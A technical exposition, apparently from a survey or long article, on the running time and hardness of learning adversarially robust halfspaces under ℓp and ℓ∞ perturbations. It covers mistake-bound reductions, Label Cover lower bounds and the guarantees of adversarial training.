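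The coin shortens the proof, but the learner doesn't need it to decide when to stop. It can instead compute the error of every w it produces and keep the best. After M good examples, the online learner cannot fail on any other good example, so its error on the sample is at most OPT. The success probability rises to at least (δ/(1 + δ))^M.

### The running time

About 2.3 · (4/δ)^(M+1) runs are enough for at least one success with probability 90 per cent, and each run takes time polynomial in d, M and the size of the sample. For δ up to one half, 4/δ is at most (1/δ)³. Inserting Gentile's bound for M gives the total time for a finite p of at least 2:

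(1/δ)^O(p/(ν²γ²)) · poly(d/ε).

If γ, ν, δ and p are constants, this is polynomial in d and 1/ε. The table shows the first factor for δ = 0.1 and M = 1/(ν²γ²), treating every hidden constant as one.

| Slack ν | Radius γ | Mistake bound M | Success chance per run, with the coin | Without the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 6 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 400 | about 10⁻⁶⁴² | about 10⁻⁴¹⁷ |
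| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10,000 | about 10⁻¹⁶⁰²² | about 10⁻¹⁰⁴¹⁴ |

At a billion runs per second, the first row would take about 130 billion years with the coin and about three years without it. The other rows are infeasible either way. These worst-case guarantees assume that good examples are as rare in T as the proof allows in every round, and that the online learner makes as many mistakes as its bound allows. In the three-example sample, one run in six succeeds, even though M can be as large as 12.

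Drawing from T keeps ε out of the exponential part of the running time. A learner could instead try every sequence of M examples from the sample. One sequence contains exactly the good examples the online learner needs, so this search reaches error OPT + ε with no factor 1 + δ. But with m examples it tries m^M sequences. For ν = γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the sample has about 12,800 examples, and the search tries 10⁶⁶ sequences, compared with about 10¹⁷ runs of the randomized method. Since m grows with 1/ε, the search takes time (1/ε)^O(1/γ²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The running time of Shai Ben-David and Hans Simon's 2000 algorithm has the same form, and the clique result shows why a learner with δ = 0 can't avoid some dependence of this kind.

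The last step is to generalize from the sample to new data. Diakonikolas and colleagues run the search at radius (1 − ν/2)γ, which leaves half of the slack for generalization. With enough examples, a halfspace's error on new data at radius (1 − ν)γ is at most ε/2 more than its error on the sample at radius (1 − ν/2)γ. This takes on the order of p/(ε²ν²γ²) examples, regardless of dimension, but halving the slack for the search makes M four times as large. In low dimensions, the learner can instead use the sample bound of order d/ε², which holds at every radius, so the search can use all the slack.

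### Norms with p below 2

The published theorem covers 2 ≤ p < ∞ and p = ∞. A copy of the abstract by Diakonikolas and colleagues on Google Research's website gives the range as 1 < p < ∞, but no theorem in the NeurIPS version covers p below 2.

The argument about runs works for any norm, so only a mistake bound is still needed. A bound of order 1/γ² can't hold for every norm. Suppose there are n examples, where the i-th has a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. Whatever their labels, the weight vector made of those labels has score 1 on each example. Its dual norm is n^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so its margin is n^(−1/q). An opponent can show the examples one at a time and give each the label that the learner's current halfspace gets wrong. This forces n mistakes at γ = n^(−1/q), so M is at least (1/γ)^q.

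For p = 2, this lower bound is 1/γ², in line with the Perceptron bound. For p = 1.5, q is 3, so at γ = 0.1 the opponent can force 1,000 mistakes, compared with 100 for p = 2. The exponent q grows without limit as p approaches 1. For ℓ1 perturbations, the opponent can force d mistakes even at a radius close to 1, so no mistake bound for that case can be independent of the dimension.

### The earlier algorithm for ℓ2 perturbations

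The 2019 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues gave a similar guarantee for ℓ2 perturbations with a more complicated method, which also builds up w in stages from the examples that the current w gets wrong.

1. Start at w = 0.
2. Take all the examples on which w fails at radius γ/2 and find the directions in which they are most spread out. These are the leading eigenvectors of the average of xxᵀ over those examples.
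3. Guess a number k and a vector in the span of the top k eigenvectors, and add the vector to w.
4. Repeat from step 2. Try all combinations of guesses on a fine grid, and keep the halfspace with the fewest failures at radius γ/2.

If w is not good enough, w⋆ has margin γ on at least a fraction δ/2 of the examples w gets wrong. On each of these, the scores of w⋆ and w differ by at least γ/2. The mean squared score of w⋆ − w over all the examples w gets wrong is therefore at least (δ/2)(γ²/4) = δγ²/8. The inputs have length at most 1, so the eigenvalues sum to at most 1. So for some k, the top k eigenvectors contain at least kδγ²/8 of the squared length of w⋆ − w. Guessing that part correctly removes it from w⋆ − w. The squared length starts at 1, so the values of k add up to at most 8/(δγ²) over all stages. The grid has about (1/(δγ))^O(k) points per stage.

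The 2019 algorithm's total time is poly(d/ε) · 2^O(1/(δγ²)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. In the 2020 algorithm's running time, δ is in the base instead of the exponent. With both times written as powers of 2, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the exponent by ten for the 2019 algorithm but only roughly doubles it for the 2020 one. A smaller δ reduces the progress of each stage in the 2019 algorithm. In the 2020 algorithm, δ affects only how often the online learner draws a good example, not how much progress it makes from one.

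A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues asked whether one could make the same argument with the Perceptron alone, by guessing the O(1/γ²) examples that make up its weight vector. This works for ℓ2 perturbations because the robust Perceptron has the mistake bound that the reduction requires.

The 2019 paper also gives a faster proper learner for cases where a larger error is acceptable. If the error may be α times the best error, for a large α, the running time is poly(d) · (1/ε)^O(1/(αγ)²), again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. At γ = 0.1, allowing α = 5 reduces 1/(αγ)² from about 100 to 4. At α = 1/γ, the exponent is about 1 and the guarantee is comparable to the Perceptron's.

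This learner estimates the Chow parameters of the best halfspace h, which are the d coordinates of the average of h(x)x over the inputs. If another classifier disagrees with h on a fraction OPT + τ of inputs, the margin implies that its Chow parameters differ from those of h by at least τγ in ℓ2 distance, so a good estimate of the parameters leads to a good classifier. Wrong labels distort the obvious estimate, the average of yx over the sample. To correct it, the algorithm guesses on the order of 1/(αγ)² inputs, up to a logarithmic factor, whose span contains most of the distortion, and then guesses the correct values within that span.

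### Why the exponent 1/γ² is nearly optimal

The 2019 paper proves that, under the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, no proper learner achieves a constant factor α in time 2^((1/γ)^c) · poly(d, 1/ε) for any constant c < 2. The same limit on the dependence on γ holds even for learners allowed time nearly exponential in d, such as 2^(d^0.99).

The proof starts from a constraint satisfaction problem. There are many variables, each with a few possible values, and each constraint lists the combinations of values it accepts for k of the variables. The reduction creates one weight for every accepted combination of every constraint. Up to small adjustments that create the margin, the examples encode these conditions:

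- Every weight is at least zero.
- For every constraint, the weights of its accepted combinations sum to at least one unit.
- For every variable and every value, the weights of all the combinations that give the variable this value sum to zero.

An assignment that satisfies every constraint gives a halfspace with one unit of weight on the chosen combination of each constraint. This halfspace violates only the last kind of condition, once per variable, for the value the variable takes. If no assignment satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the constraints, the combinations chosen for different constraints disagree about many variables. Several values of the same variable then carry weight, and each one violates a condition. To rule out α = 100 with k = 2, the reduction requires problems where either some assignment satisfies every constraint or none satisfies more than one constraint in 64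 million. Under the hypothesis, a theorem of Dana Moshkovitz and Ran Raz implies that telling these two cases apart takes time nearly exponential in the problem size n.

The intended halfspace has about n equal nonzero weights. Scaling the weight vector to length 1 makes each weight about 1/√n, so the margin is of order 1/√n. A learner with running time 2^((1/γ)^1.99) would therefore solve the constraint problem in time about 2^(n^0.995), which contradicts the theorem.

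In the second case, every halfspace has a large error even on unperturbed inputs. A proper learner therefore can't avoid this lower bound by accepting a smaller radius, even at ν = 1, where its test inputs are unperturbed. According to the 2020 paper, the bound also shows that the paper's algorithm is nearly optimal for constant p ≥ 2. The small remaining gap in the exponent closes under the stronger Gap-ETH, the assumption that even approximating 3SAT takes exponential time. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the algorithm takes d^O(log(1/δ)/(ν²γ²)) · poly(1/ε) time, and a separate lower bound shows that the dependence on d is unavoidable for small ν.

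### Improper learners with exponent 1/γ

A learner that may output something other than a halfspace can be faster. In *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan (2010) gave an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in exp(L log(L/ε)), where L is about 1/γ. They replace the sign function's jump at the boundary with a continuous ramp of slope L, which must be of order 1/γ for the ramp to rise within distance γ of the boundary. They also proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that no algorithm can run in time polynomial in L. Birnbaum and Shalev-Shwartz (2012) reduced the exponent to about 1/(αγ) for learners allowed α times the best error.

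The guarantee for these learners bounds only their plain error, relative to the best halfspace's robust error at radius γ. The table compares them with the 2020 method on this easier goal, with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and all constants set to one.

| Radius γ | Proper learner: runs, (1/δ)^(1/γ²) | Proper learner: examples, 1/(ε²γ²) | Improper learner: time, (1/(γε))^(1/γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10⁴ | 1,600 | 1,600 |
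| 0.2 | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 | 10²³ |

If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, the improper algorithms and the lower bound for proper learners together show that requiring a halfspace as output makes the problem harder. But the improper learners also need a number of examples exponential in 1/γ, because they solve a convex program over a much larger set of features. The proper learner's sample size grows only as 1/γ². According to the 2019 paper, its proper algorithm may also be faster in practice for moderate γ, because it avoids convex optimization.

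An improper learner's output is not guaranteed to be robust at any radius. Whether a much faster improper learner can achieve low robust error on arbitrary data was an open problem in the 2020 paper.

### Gaussian-like data and the unit ball

The theorems assume that every input has norm at most 1, so γ is really a ratio: the adversary's radius divided by the length of the longest input. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that their results extend to larger domains, with a necessary dependence on the diameter. For Gaussian data this dependence is severe, because a perturbation of size r corresponds to γ ≈ r/√d. The mistake bound becomes

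M ≈ 1/(ν²γ²) = d/(ν²r²).

The running time is then exponential in the dimension. With d = 100, r = 0.1 and ν = 0.5, M is 40,000, and the learner needs about 10⁴¹⁶⁵⁶ runs even without the coin. By comparison, listing every pattern of robust errors on the sample takes at most about 10³⁰⁸ steps for ε = 0.05, and it finds the best halfspace on the sample at the full radius. Even r = 1 gives M = 400 and 10⁴¹⁷ runs. The problem is also pointless at that radius, because 68 per cent of Gaussian inputs lie within distance 1 of any boundary through the origin, so every such halfspace has robust error of at least 68 per cent. The 2019 paper notes more generally that exhaustive search is faster than an algorithm exponential in 1/γ² once γ falls below about 1/√d.

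The algorithm runs in polynomial time when γ is at least of order 1/√(log d). For d = 10,000, this is a radius of about 0.33, again with constants set to one. At that margin, the direction of w⋆ must account for at least 11 per cent of the squared length of almost every input, whereas in Gaussian data each direction accounts for 0.01 per cent on average.

Random projection explains why 1/γ² plays the role of a dimension. Projecting inputs of length 1 onto about (log(1/ε))/γ² random directions changes most margins by less than γ/2, so a problem with a large margin can be reduced to a low-dimensional one. The 2019 learner for large α uses this step to replace a factor of roughly d^(1/(αγ)²) in its running time with a fixed polynomial in d. For Gaussian data with r at most 1, 1/γ² is at least d, so the projection doesn't reduce the dimension.

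The lower bound doesn't show that learning from Gaussian data is hard. Its examples are a polynomial number of mostly sparse inputs, built so that a good halfspace encodes the solution of a constraint problem, and a Gaussian distribution has no such structure.

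## Perturbing every coordinate at once: why the ℓ∞ case costs more

An ℓ∞ adversary with radius γ can change every coordinate of an input by up to γ at the same time. The algorithm that guesses which examples to trust also works against this adversary, but its running time depends much more heavily on the dimension. For constant ν and δ, Diakonikolas and colleagues give the running times

2^O(1/γ²) · poly(d/ε) for ℓp perturbations with a constant p ≥ 2,

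d^O(1/γ²) · poly(1/ε) for ℓ∞ perturbations.

Both running times are polynomial in d when γ is constant, but the degree for ℓ∞ grows as γ shrinks. The table sets the hidden constants to one and leaves out the fixed polynomial in d from the ℓ2 column.

| Radius γ | Dimension d | ℓ2: 2^(1/γ²) | ℓ∞: d^(1/γ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 784 | 16 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 16 | 10¹⁶ |
| 0.1 | 784 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁸⁹ |
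| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁰⁰ |

At γ = 0.1, doubling the dimension d multiplies the running time by about 10³⁰ in the ℓ∞ case, but only by a fixed factor in the ℓ2 case, such as 8 if the running time grows as d³.

### Where the factor log d comes from

The running time is about (1/δ)^M, where M is the online learner's mistake bound. Gentile (2001) proved in *A New Approximate Maximal Margin Classification Algorithm* that M is of order (p − 1)/(ν²γ²) for ℓp perturbations. This bound is infinite at p = ∞, but a large finite p can approximate the ℓ∞ case. With p = ln d, the ℓp norm of a vector is between 1 and d^(1/p) = e times its ℓ∞ norm. Gentile notes that with p logarithmic in the dimension, the algorithm behaves much like older multiplicative algorithms such as Littlestone's Winnow.

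The log d in the bound comes from the multiplicative update that mirror descent uses for ℓ∞ perturbations. The learner again keeps a positive and a negative copy of each weight, and all 2d numbers start at 1/(2d). After a mistake on (x, y), it multiplies the positive copy of weight j by exp(νγyxⱼ) and the negative copy by exp(−νγyxⱼ), then rescales all 2d numbers to sum to 1.

Write the best halfspace w⋆ in the same form, and measure its distance from the current numbers by relative entropy: the sum of each target number times the logarithm of its ratio to the current one. This distance is at most ln(2d) at the start and can never be negative. On a mistake, w⋆ scores at least γ and the current w scores at most (1 − ν)γ. The update therefore gains at least νγ · νγ and loses at most half of that to the curvature of the exponential. The distance falls by at least ν²γ²/2 per mistake, and so

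M ≤ 2 ln(2d)/(ν²γ²).

For d = 784 and ν = γ = 0.5, this is 235 mistakes, compared with fewer than 64 for the robust Perceptron under ℓ2 perturbations.

No online learner can avoid the dependence on d. Suppose the inputs have coordinates ±1 and the label equals one of the coordinates, unknown to the learner. An opponent can show an input that is +1 on half of the remaining candidate coordinates and −1 on the other half, then declare the learner's answer wrong. Each round eliminates about half of the candidates, so with 784 coordinates the opponent can force nine mistakes. The halfspace with all its weight on a remaining coordinate has ℓ∞ margin 1 on every example, the largest possible value. If the ℓ2 margin were 1, every input would equal w⋆ or −w⋆, and a single mistake would reveal the answer.

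A factor of log d in M becomes a power of d in the running time because (1/δ)^(log d) = d^(log(1/δ)). The full bound is d^O(log(1/δ)/(ν²γ²)) · poly(1/ε). The sample size grows much less, from order 1/(ε²ν²γ²) to order (log d)/(ε²ν²γ²), which is a factor of about 7 for images with 784 pixels.

### The same γ in two norms

The theorems assume that inputs have norm at most 1 in the same norm that limits the adversary's perturbations, so γ = 0.1 describes different adversaries in the two columns of the table. Images with 784 pixels, each between −1 and 1, satisfy the ℓ∞ assumption as they are. Their ℓ2 length can reach √784 = 28, so the ℓ2 theorem applies only after we divide every image by 28. On the original scale, γ = 0.1 then allows ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 2.8.

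Changing every pixel by 0.1 also produces a perturbation of length 2.8, so the ℓ2 adversary can make every perturbation that the ℓ∞ adversary can, and others. Any halfspace that withstands the ℓ2 adversary at γ = 0.1 therefore withstands the ℓ∞ adversary at the same γ.

A margin of γ in ℓ∞ does not guarantee the same margin in ℓ2. Suppose one pixel always equals 0.1 times the label and the other pixels are arbitrary. The boundary of the halfspace that uses only this pixel is at distance 0.1 from every input in either norm. This gives γ = 0.1 for ℓ∞, but only γ ≈ 0.0036 for ℓ2 after division by 28.

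At equal γ, the best halfspace's robust error is therefore never higher under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2, and it can be much lower. The ℓ∞ learner has to compete with this lower error, which is harder. Using the ℓ2 algorithm instead would be far worse, because it would need γ ≈ 0.0036 to compete with the one-pixel halfspace. At that γ, 2^(1/γ²) is about 10²³⁶⁰⁰, and the algorithm's output might still fail against the ℓ∞ adversary. Consistent with this, Gentile found in experiments on artificial data that his algorithm with p > 2 largely outperformed the version with p = 2 when the correct weight vector had few nonzero entries.

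### A matching lower bound

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that a proper learner can't do much better than d^O(1/γ²). There is a constant ν > 0 such that no proper learner has robust error at most 1.5 · OPT + ε at radius (1 − ν)γ in time

f(1/γ) · d^o(1/γ²) · poly(1/ε),

for any function f. The function f may grow as fast as one likes. A learner that takes time 2^(2^(1/γ)) · d¹⁰ is ruled out, for example, even though it would be polynomial in d with a fixed degree.

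The proof assumes Gap-ETH, a hypothesis about the problem 3SAT. A 3SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of up to three conditions to hold, such as "x₁ is true or x₅ is false". Trying all assignments takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that no algorithm can decide in 2^o(n) time whether some assignment satisfies every clause. Gap-ETH states that, for some constant ζ > 0, no randomized 2^o(n)-time algorithm can distinguish formulas with a satisfying assignment from formulas where every assignment violates at least a fraction ζ of the clauses. Gap-ETH is the stronger assumption because it rules out even algorithms that may answer arbitrarily on the formulas in between.

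### Label Cover

The proof passes through an intermediate problem called Label Cover. Suppose four people each choose one of two trips.

| Person | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Rome in May | Paris in June |
| Ben | Rome in June | Paris in May |
| Cat | Rome in May | Paris in June |
| Dan | Rome in June | Paris in May |

Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan can each visit Rome in June or Paris in May. Ann and Ben want to visit the same city, and so do Cat and Dan. Ann and Cat want to travel in the same month, and so do Ben and Dan. If everyone chooses Rome, all four wishes are satisfied. If Ann and Dan choose Rome while Ben and Cat choose Paris, none is. If Dan's options were Rome in May and Paris in June instead, no set of choices would satisfy more than three wishes.

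In the general problem, the people are called left vertices and the trips are their labels. Each wish is a right vertex connected to Δ people, where Δ = 2 in the example. Every connection has a rule that turns a person's label into an answer, such as the trip's city. A labelling covers a wish if all Δ people give the same answer. It weakly covers the wish if at least two of them do, which is the same when Δ = 2. The reduction also requires that the wishes split into groups in which every person appears exactly once. In the example, the two city wishes form one group and the two month wishes form the other.

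Trying every labelling takes time n^O(k) on an instance of size n with k left vertices. Manurangsi proved that under Gap-ETH this is essentially optimal, even for approximate solutions (*Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage*, 2019). In the version Diakonikolas and colleagues use, no algorithm running in time f(k) · n^o(k) can distinguish instances where some labelling covers every wish from instances where no labelling weakly covers more than a tiny constant fraction μ of the wishes.

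A left vertex of the Label Cover instance stands for a random-looking set of about N/k of the 3SAT formula's N variables, and its labels are truth assignments to that set. Each left vertex has 2^O(N/k) labels, so trying all combinations for k vertices takes 2^O(N) steps, about as long as it takes to try every assignment to the formula. An algorithm that solved the Label Cover instance in n^o(k) time would therefore solve 3SAT in 2^o(N) time.

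It is hard to make μ small without reducing the exponent in the lower bound. The standard technique, parallel repetition, squares the number of left vertices each time it is applied, so the exponent in an n^k lower bound would fall to roughly √k, then k^(1/4), and so on. Manurangsi avoided this with a theorem about when many local assignments that partly agree must come from one global assignment.

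### Why constraints on few coordinates give a margin of 1/k

To turn Label Cover into a learning problem, we can give the halfspace one weight for each person-trip pair. A labelling then corresponds to a weight vector with 1/k on each chosen trip and 0 elsewhere. The weights have to be this small because the dual norm for ℓ∞ perturbations is the ℓ1 norm, so the k nonzero weights can sum to at most 1. For ℓ2 perturbations, each weight could be 1/√k.

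Earlier reductions, including the one behind the ℓ2 lower bound, use examples that each involve only a few nonzero weights. For instance, an example might require a person's weights to sum to at least 1/k, minus some slack that creates the margin. Every score is then a sum of a few terms of size 1/k, so no margin can exceed order 1/k.

Raising the slack doesn't help, because if γ is much larger than 1/k, the all-zeros vector satisfies every constraint with almost the full margin, and it contains no information about the labelling.

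When γ is of order 1/k, the hardness of Label Cover gives a lower bound of only d^Ω(1/γ). At γ = 0.1, with constants set to one, the lower bound's exponent would be 10, while the algorithm's is 100. Closing this gap requires a reduction with margins of order 1/√k, so that k is proportional to 1/γ².

### Random signs

Diakonikolas and colleagues get the larger margin from examples that involve all k nonzero weights at once. Each of these examples tests a whole group of constraints.

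1. Pick a group of wishes at random.
2. For every wish in the group and every possible answer, toss a coin to get a sign, +1 or −1.
3. Give each person-and-trip coordinate of the input the sign of the answer that the trip produces. Label the input +.

In the city example, Ann and Ben share one coin toss for Rome and one for Paris, and Cat and Dan share another two. If everyone chooses Rome, which satisfies every wish, Ann's weight gets the same sign as Ben's, and Cat's gets the same sign as Dan's. The score is then the sum of two random signs, each multiplied by 1/2. If Ann and Dan choose Rome while Ben and Cat choose Paris, each weight gets its own random sign, and the score is the sum of the four signs, each multiplied by 1/4. The score reaches 1 with probability 1/4 in the first case and 1/16 in the second, so at radius 0.7 the first labelling passes 25 per cent of the tests and the second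 passes about 6 per cent.

The gap becomes much larger when each wish involves more people. A labelling that covers every wish produces k/Δ terms of size Δ/k, and their sum with random signs is typically about √(Δ/k). A labelling that weakly covers no wish produces k terms of size 1/k, and their sum is typically only about √(1/k), because opposite signs cancel more completely among many small terms than among a few large ones.

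With k = 10,000 and Δ = 100, these typical sizes are 0.1 and 0.01. At radius 0.05, the first labelling passes about 31 per cent of the tests, and the second passes about three in ten million. An example involving only a few weights would have a score of around 0.0001.

### Preventing a halfspace from cheating

A halfspace doesn't have to correspond to a labelling. It could put all its weight on one trip, and its score on every test would be 1 or −1. It would pass half of the tests however few wishes can be satisfied together. The reduction therefore includes other examples that force the weights to be spread evenly. It also adds a reference coordinate to measure the weights against, as the clique reduction does. At the full radius γ, these checks encode the following conditions:

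- The reference weight is at least 1/2.
- The other weights sum to at least 1/2.
- For every set of people, the weights sum to at least 1/(2k) per person.
- For every small set of person-and-answer combinations, the matching weights sum to at least zero and to at most 1/(2k) per combination.

Because the absolute weights sum to at most 1, the first two conditions rule out negative weights. The intended halfspace has weight 1/2 on the reference coordinate and 1/(2k) on each chosen trip, and it satisfies every condition.

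The reduction makes the tests so rare that failing a single check adds more error than failing every test. The number of checks grows like n raised to a small multiple of √k, so the tests have total probability n^(−O(√k)). The best halfspace's error and the ε given to the learner are just as small. The lower bound still holds, because poly(1/ε) is then only n^O(√k), far below n^k. The theorem leaves open whether a proper learner whose running time may grow faster than polynomially in 1/ε can be fast at a fixed ε, such as 1 per cent.

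Suppose a halfspace passes all the checks and at least 4 per cent of the tests. Then in at least 1 per cent of the groups, it passes the test with probability at least 1 per cent. A sum of terms with random signs can reach γ that often only if the squares of the terms add up to at least 0.01γ². With the paper's constants, this is about 100 times the sum of squares for evenly spread weights whose answers never agree, so the weights of different people must often produce the same answer. If we pick a trip for each person at random, with probability proportional to the trip's weight, the resulting labelling weakly covers at least a fraction μ of the wishes on average.

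If no labelling does this well, every halfspace fails more than 96 per cent of the tests. If some labelling satisfies every constraint, the intended halfspace fails at most 60 per cent. A learner within a factor 1.5 of the best error would distinguish the two cases. Since k is proportional to 1/γ², such a learner running in time f(1/γ) · d^o(1/γ²) · poly(1/ε) would solve Label Cover in time g(k) · n^o(k) for some function g, contradicting Manurangsi's theorem.

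### How far the lower bound reaches

The lower bound for ℓ∞ holds under narrower conditions than the one for ℓ2 perturbations that Diakonikolas and colleagues had proved in 2019.

| | ℓ2 perturbations (2019) | ℓ∞ perturbations (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed, with poly(d, 1/ε) or poly(1/ε) left out | about 2^(1/γ²) | d^Ω(1/γ²) |
| Approximation factors ruled out | every constant | every constant below 2 |
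| Radius slack ν | up to 1 | one small constant |
| Assumption | ETH, or Gap-ETH for the exact exponent | Gap-ETH |
| Learners covered | proper | proper |

The factor cannot reach 2 with random signs. A sum of random signs is negative as often as it is positive, so even the intended halfspace fails at least half of the tests, while any other halfspace fails at most all of them. Ruling out a factor of 10 would require tests that the intended halfspace passes at least 90 per cent of the time.

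The slack ν is small because a smaller test radius loosens the checks. If the learner only has to be robust at radius (1 − ν)γ, it can put about νγ more weight on one trip than its share without failing any check. Once ν is above about one half, this extra weight alone passes a test whenever its sign is positive. Such a halfspace passes about half of the tests even if almost no wishes can be satisfied together, so the reduction breaks down. The written proof uses a much smaller ν, about 10⁻²⁵, and a Δ of about 156,000, but these constants are not optimized.

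The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a much faster proper learner that is robust at, say, 0.9γ. Diakonikolas and colleagues list ν = 0.9 as an open case. Even ν = 1, where the learner only needs low plain error, was open for ℓ∞ perturbations.

No later paper appears to have removed the limits on ν or on the approximation factor, but there has been progress toward replacing the Gap-ETH assumption with ETH. Diakonikolas and colleagues observed that their theorem would hold under ETH if the Label Cover theorem did. At the time, many hardness results for approximation with a small parameter k needed Gap-ETH. The central one states that no algorithm with running time f(k) · poly(n) can distinguish a satisfiable constraint problem on k variables from one where every assignment violates a constant fraction of the constraints. *Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis under ETH* (Guruswami, Lin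 and colleagues, 2023) proved this under ETH. *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More* (Guruswami, Lin and colleagues, 2024) raised the required time to n^(k^(1−o(1))), close to the n^k of exhaustive search.

This alone does not give the ℓ∞ lower bound under ETH, because the reduction needs instances where at most a fraction μ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹³ of the wishes can be even weakly covered. The 2024 theorem guarantees only that some constant fraction of the constraints is violated, and amplifying that fraction by parallel repetition would reduce the exponent again.

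The restriction to proper learners also remains. An improper learner can again be faster in theory if only plain error matters. It can fit a polynomial of degree about (1/γ) log(1/ε) to the labels and output the polynomial's sign. This works because a polynomial of that degree can stay close to the sign of the score wherever the score is at least γ in absolute value, and remain bounded elsewhere. The fit takes time d^O(log(1/ε)/γ) and reaches plain error at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the best halfspace's robust error at radius γ. At d = 784, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is about 10⁸⁷ steps with constants set to one, compared with 10²⁸⁹ for the proper algorithm.

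Like the improper learners for ℓ2 perturbations, however, this one has no useful bound on robust error. In 2025, Lange and Vasilyan showed how to learn an improper classifier that is both accurate and robust, but their method requires inputs from a log-concave distribution.

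## Well-spread data: what adversarial training by gradient descent achieves

A halfspace can classify every input correctly and still pass very close to all of them, but not when the inputs are spread evenly in every direction. The usual assumption is that the input distribution is log-concave and isotropic, where isotropic means that it has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. The main example is the standard Gaussian, and another is the uniform distribution on a cube with side 2√3 centered at the origin. The labels can be arbitrary.

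### Why every halfspace is fairly robust

Consider the halfspace sgn(⟨w, x⟩ − b), where w has ℓ2 length 1. An ℓ2 adversary with radius r can push x across the boundary only if ⟨w, x⟩ lies within r of b, so the boundary volume depends on the data only through the distribution of ⟨w, x⟩. This distribution has variance 1 and a log-concave density, so its density never exceeds 1. The exponential distribution reaches this bound. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026) uses the more general fact that the peak of a one-dimensional log-concave density is 1/σ up to a constant factor, where σ is the standard deviation.

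The vulnerable inputs fill a slab of width 2r, so the boundary volume is at most 2r for every w, threshold b and dimension, compared with 0.8r for Gaussian data.

The density also has a constant lower bound near the mean. For r up to some constant, every halfspace through the origin therefore has boundary volume at least a constant times r, and its robust error is at least its boundary volume. On Gaussian data, the best robust error OPT of such halfspaces can be as low as 0.01 only if r is at most about 0.0125.

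Together, these two bounds turn a plain learner into a robust one. Let OPT₀ be the smallest plain error of any halfspace through the origin, and suppose a proper learner returns such a halfspace with plain error at most C · OPT₀ + ε. On Gaussian data every halfspace through the origin has the same boundary volume, which is at most OPT. OPT₀ is at most OPT too, so

robust error ≤ C · OPT₀ + ε + boundary volume ≤ (C + 1) · OPT + ε.

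The learner never needs to see a perturbed example. For other isotropic log-concave distributions the same argument works with a larger constant.

### Adversarial training with cross-entropy

Engineers usually train on perturbed examples anyway. Zou, Frei and Gu (2021) analysed what this adversarial training achieves when the labels may be wrong in arbitrary ways, in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*. Earlier guarantees, such as those of Charles and colleagues, required some halfspace to classify all the data correctly even after perturbation.

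For a neural network, finding the worst perturbation in each round is itself a hard search. For a halfspace and an ℓp ball, there is a formula for its coordinates:

δⱼ = −r · y · sgn(wⱼ) · |wⱼ|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

By the margin formula, this lowers the score by r‖w‖_q, so the loss after the attack is

L(w) = average of ℓ(y⟨w, x⟩ − r‖w‖_q).

The vector −yδ/r is the gradient of ‖w‖_q, so adversarial training is gradient descent on L for these norms too, as it was for ℓ2 perturbations on separable data.

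The first theorem covers decreasing convex losses, including cross-entropy, ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is the logistic loss under another name. It assumes p ≥ 2, inputs of ℓp norm at most 1, and two conditions on the projection of the data onto any plane through the origin: its density is at most a constant U everywhere, and it is at least a constant 1/U′ within some constant distance R of the origin. For r up to R, some iterate has robust error of order

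d^(1/4 − 1/(2p)) · √OPT + d^(1/2 − 1/p) · OPT,

up to logarithmic factors. For ℓ2 perturbations this is √OPT. At OPT = 0.01, the guarantee is about 0.1 before constants.

### Where the square root comes from

We can scale the best halfspace's weight vector to dual norm ρ and bound its loss after the attack by splitting the inputs into three groups.

- On a fraction OPT of inputs, the halfspace makes a robust error. The loss grows in proportion to the score on the wrong side, so it can be as large as about ρ.
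- On some inputs the halfspace survives the attack with a distance between 0 and γ to spare. The loss there is at most ln 2. For ℓ2 perturbations, these inputs make up a fraction of order r + γ, by the slab argument.
- On the rest, the loss is at most ℓ(ργ), which is small only if ρ is larger than 1/γ by a logarithmic factor.

The total is about OPT/γ + γ + r, and r is at most of order OPT. With OPT = 0.01, the first two terms add up to 1.01 at γ = 0.01, 0.2 at γ = 0.1 and 0.52 at γ = 0.5. Their sum is smallest at γ = √OPT, where it equals 2√OPT. Gradient descent finds a w whose loss is nearly as low, because L is convex. Every point with a robust error has loss at least ln 2, so the robust error rate of that w is at most its loss divided by ln 2.

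The square root therefore arises because the loss is unbounded. The weights must be large to make the loss small on correctly classified inputs, but large weights also increase the loss on each mislabeled input. Zou and colleagues prove only an upper bound and do not show that cross-entropy training must do this badly.

If every input lies at least γ₀ from the best halfspace's boundary, including the inputs that halfspace mislabels, the middle group can be empty. For r = (1 − ν)γ₀, the bound then improves to order OPT/(νγ₀). With γ₀ = 0.1, ν = 0.5 and OPT = 0.001, this is 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

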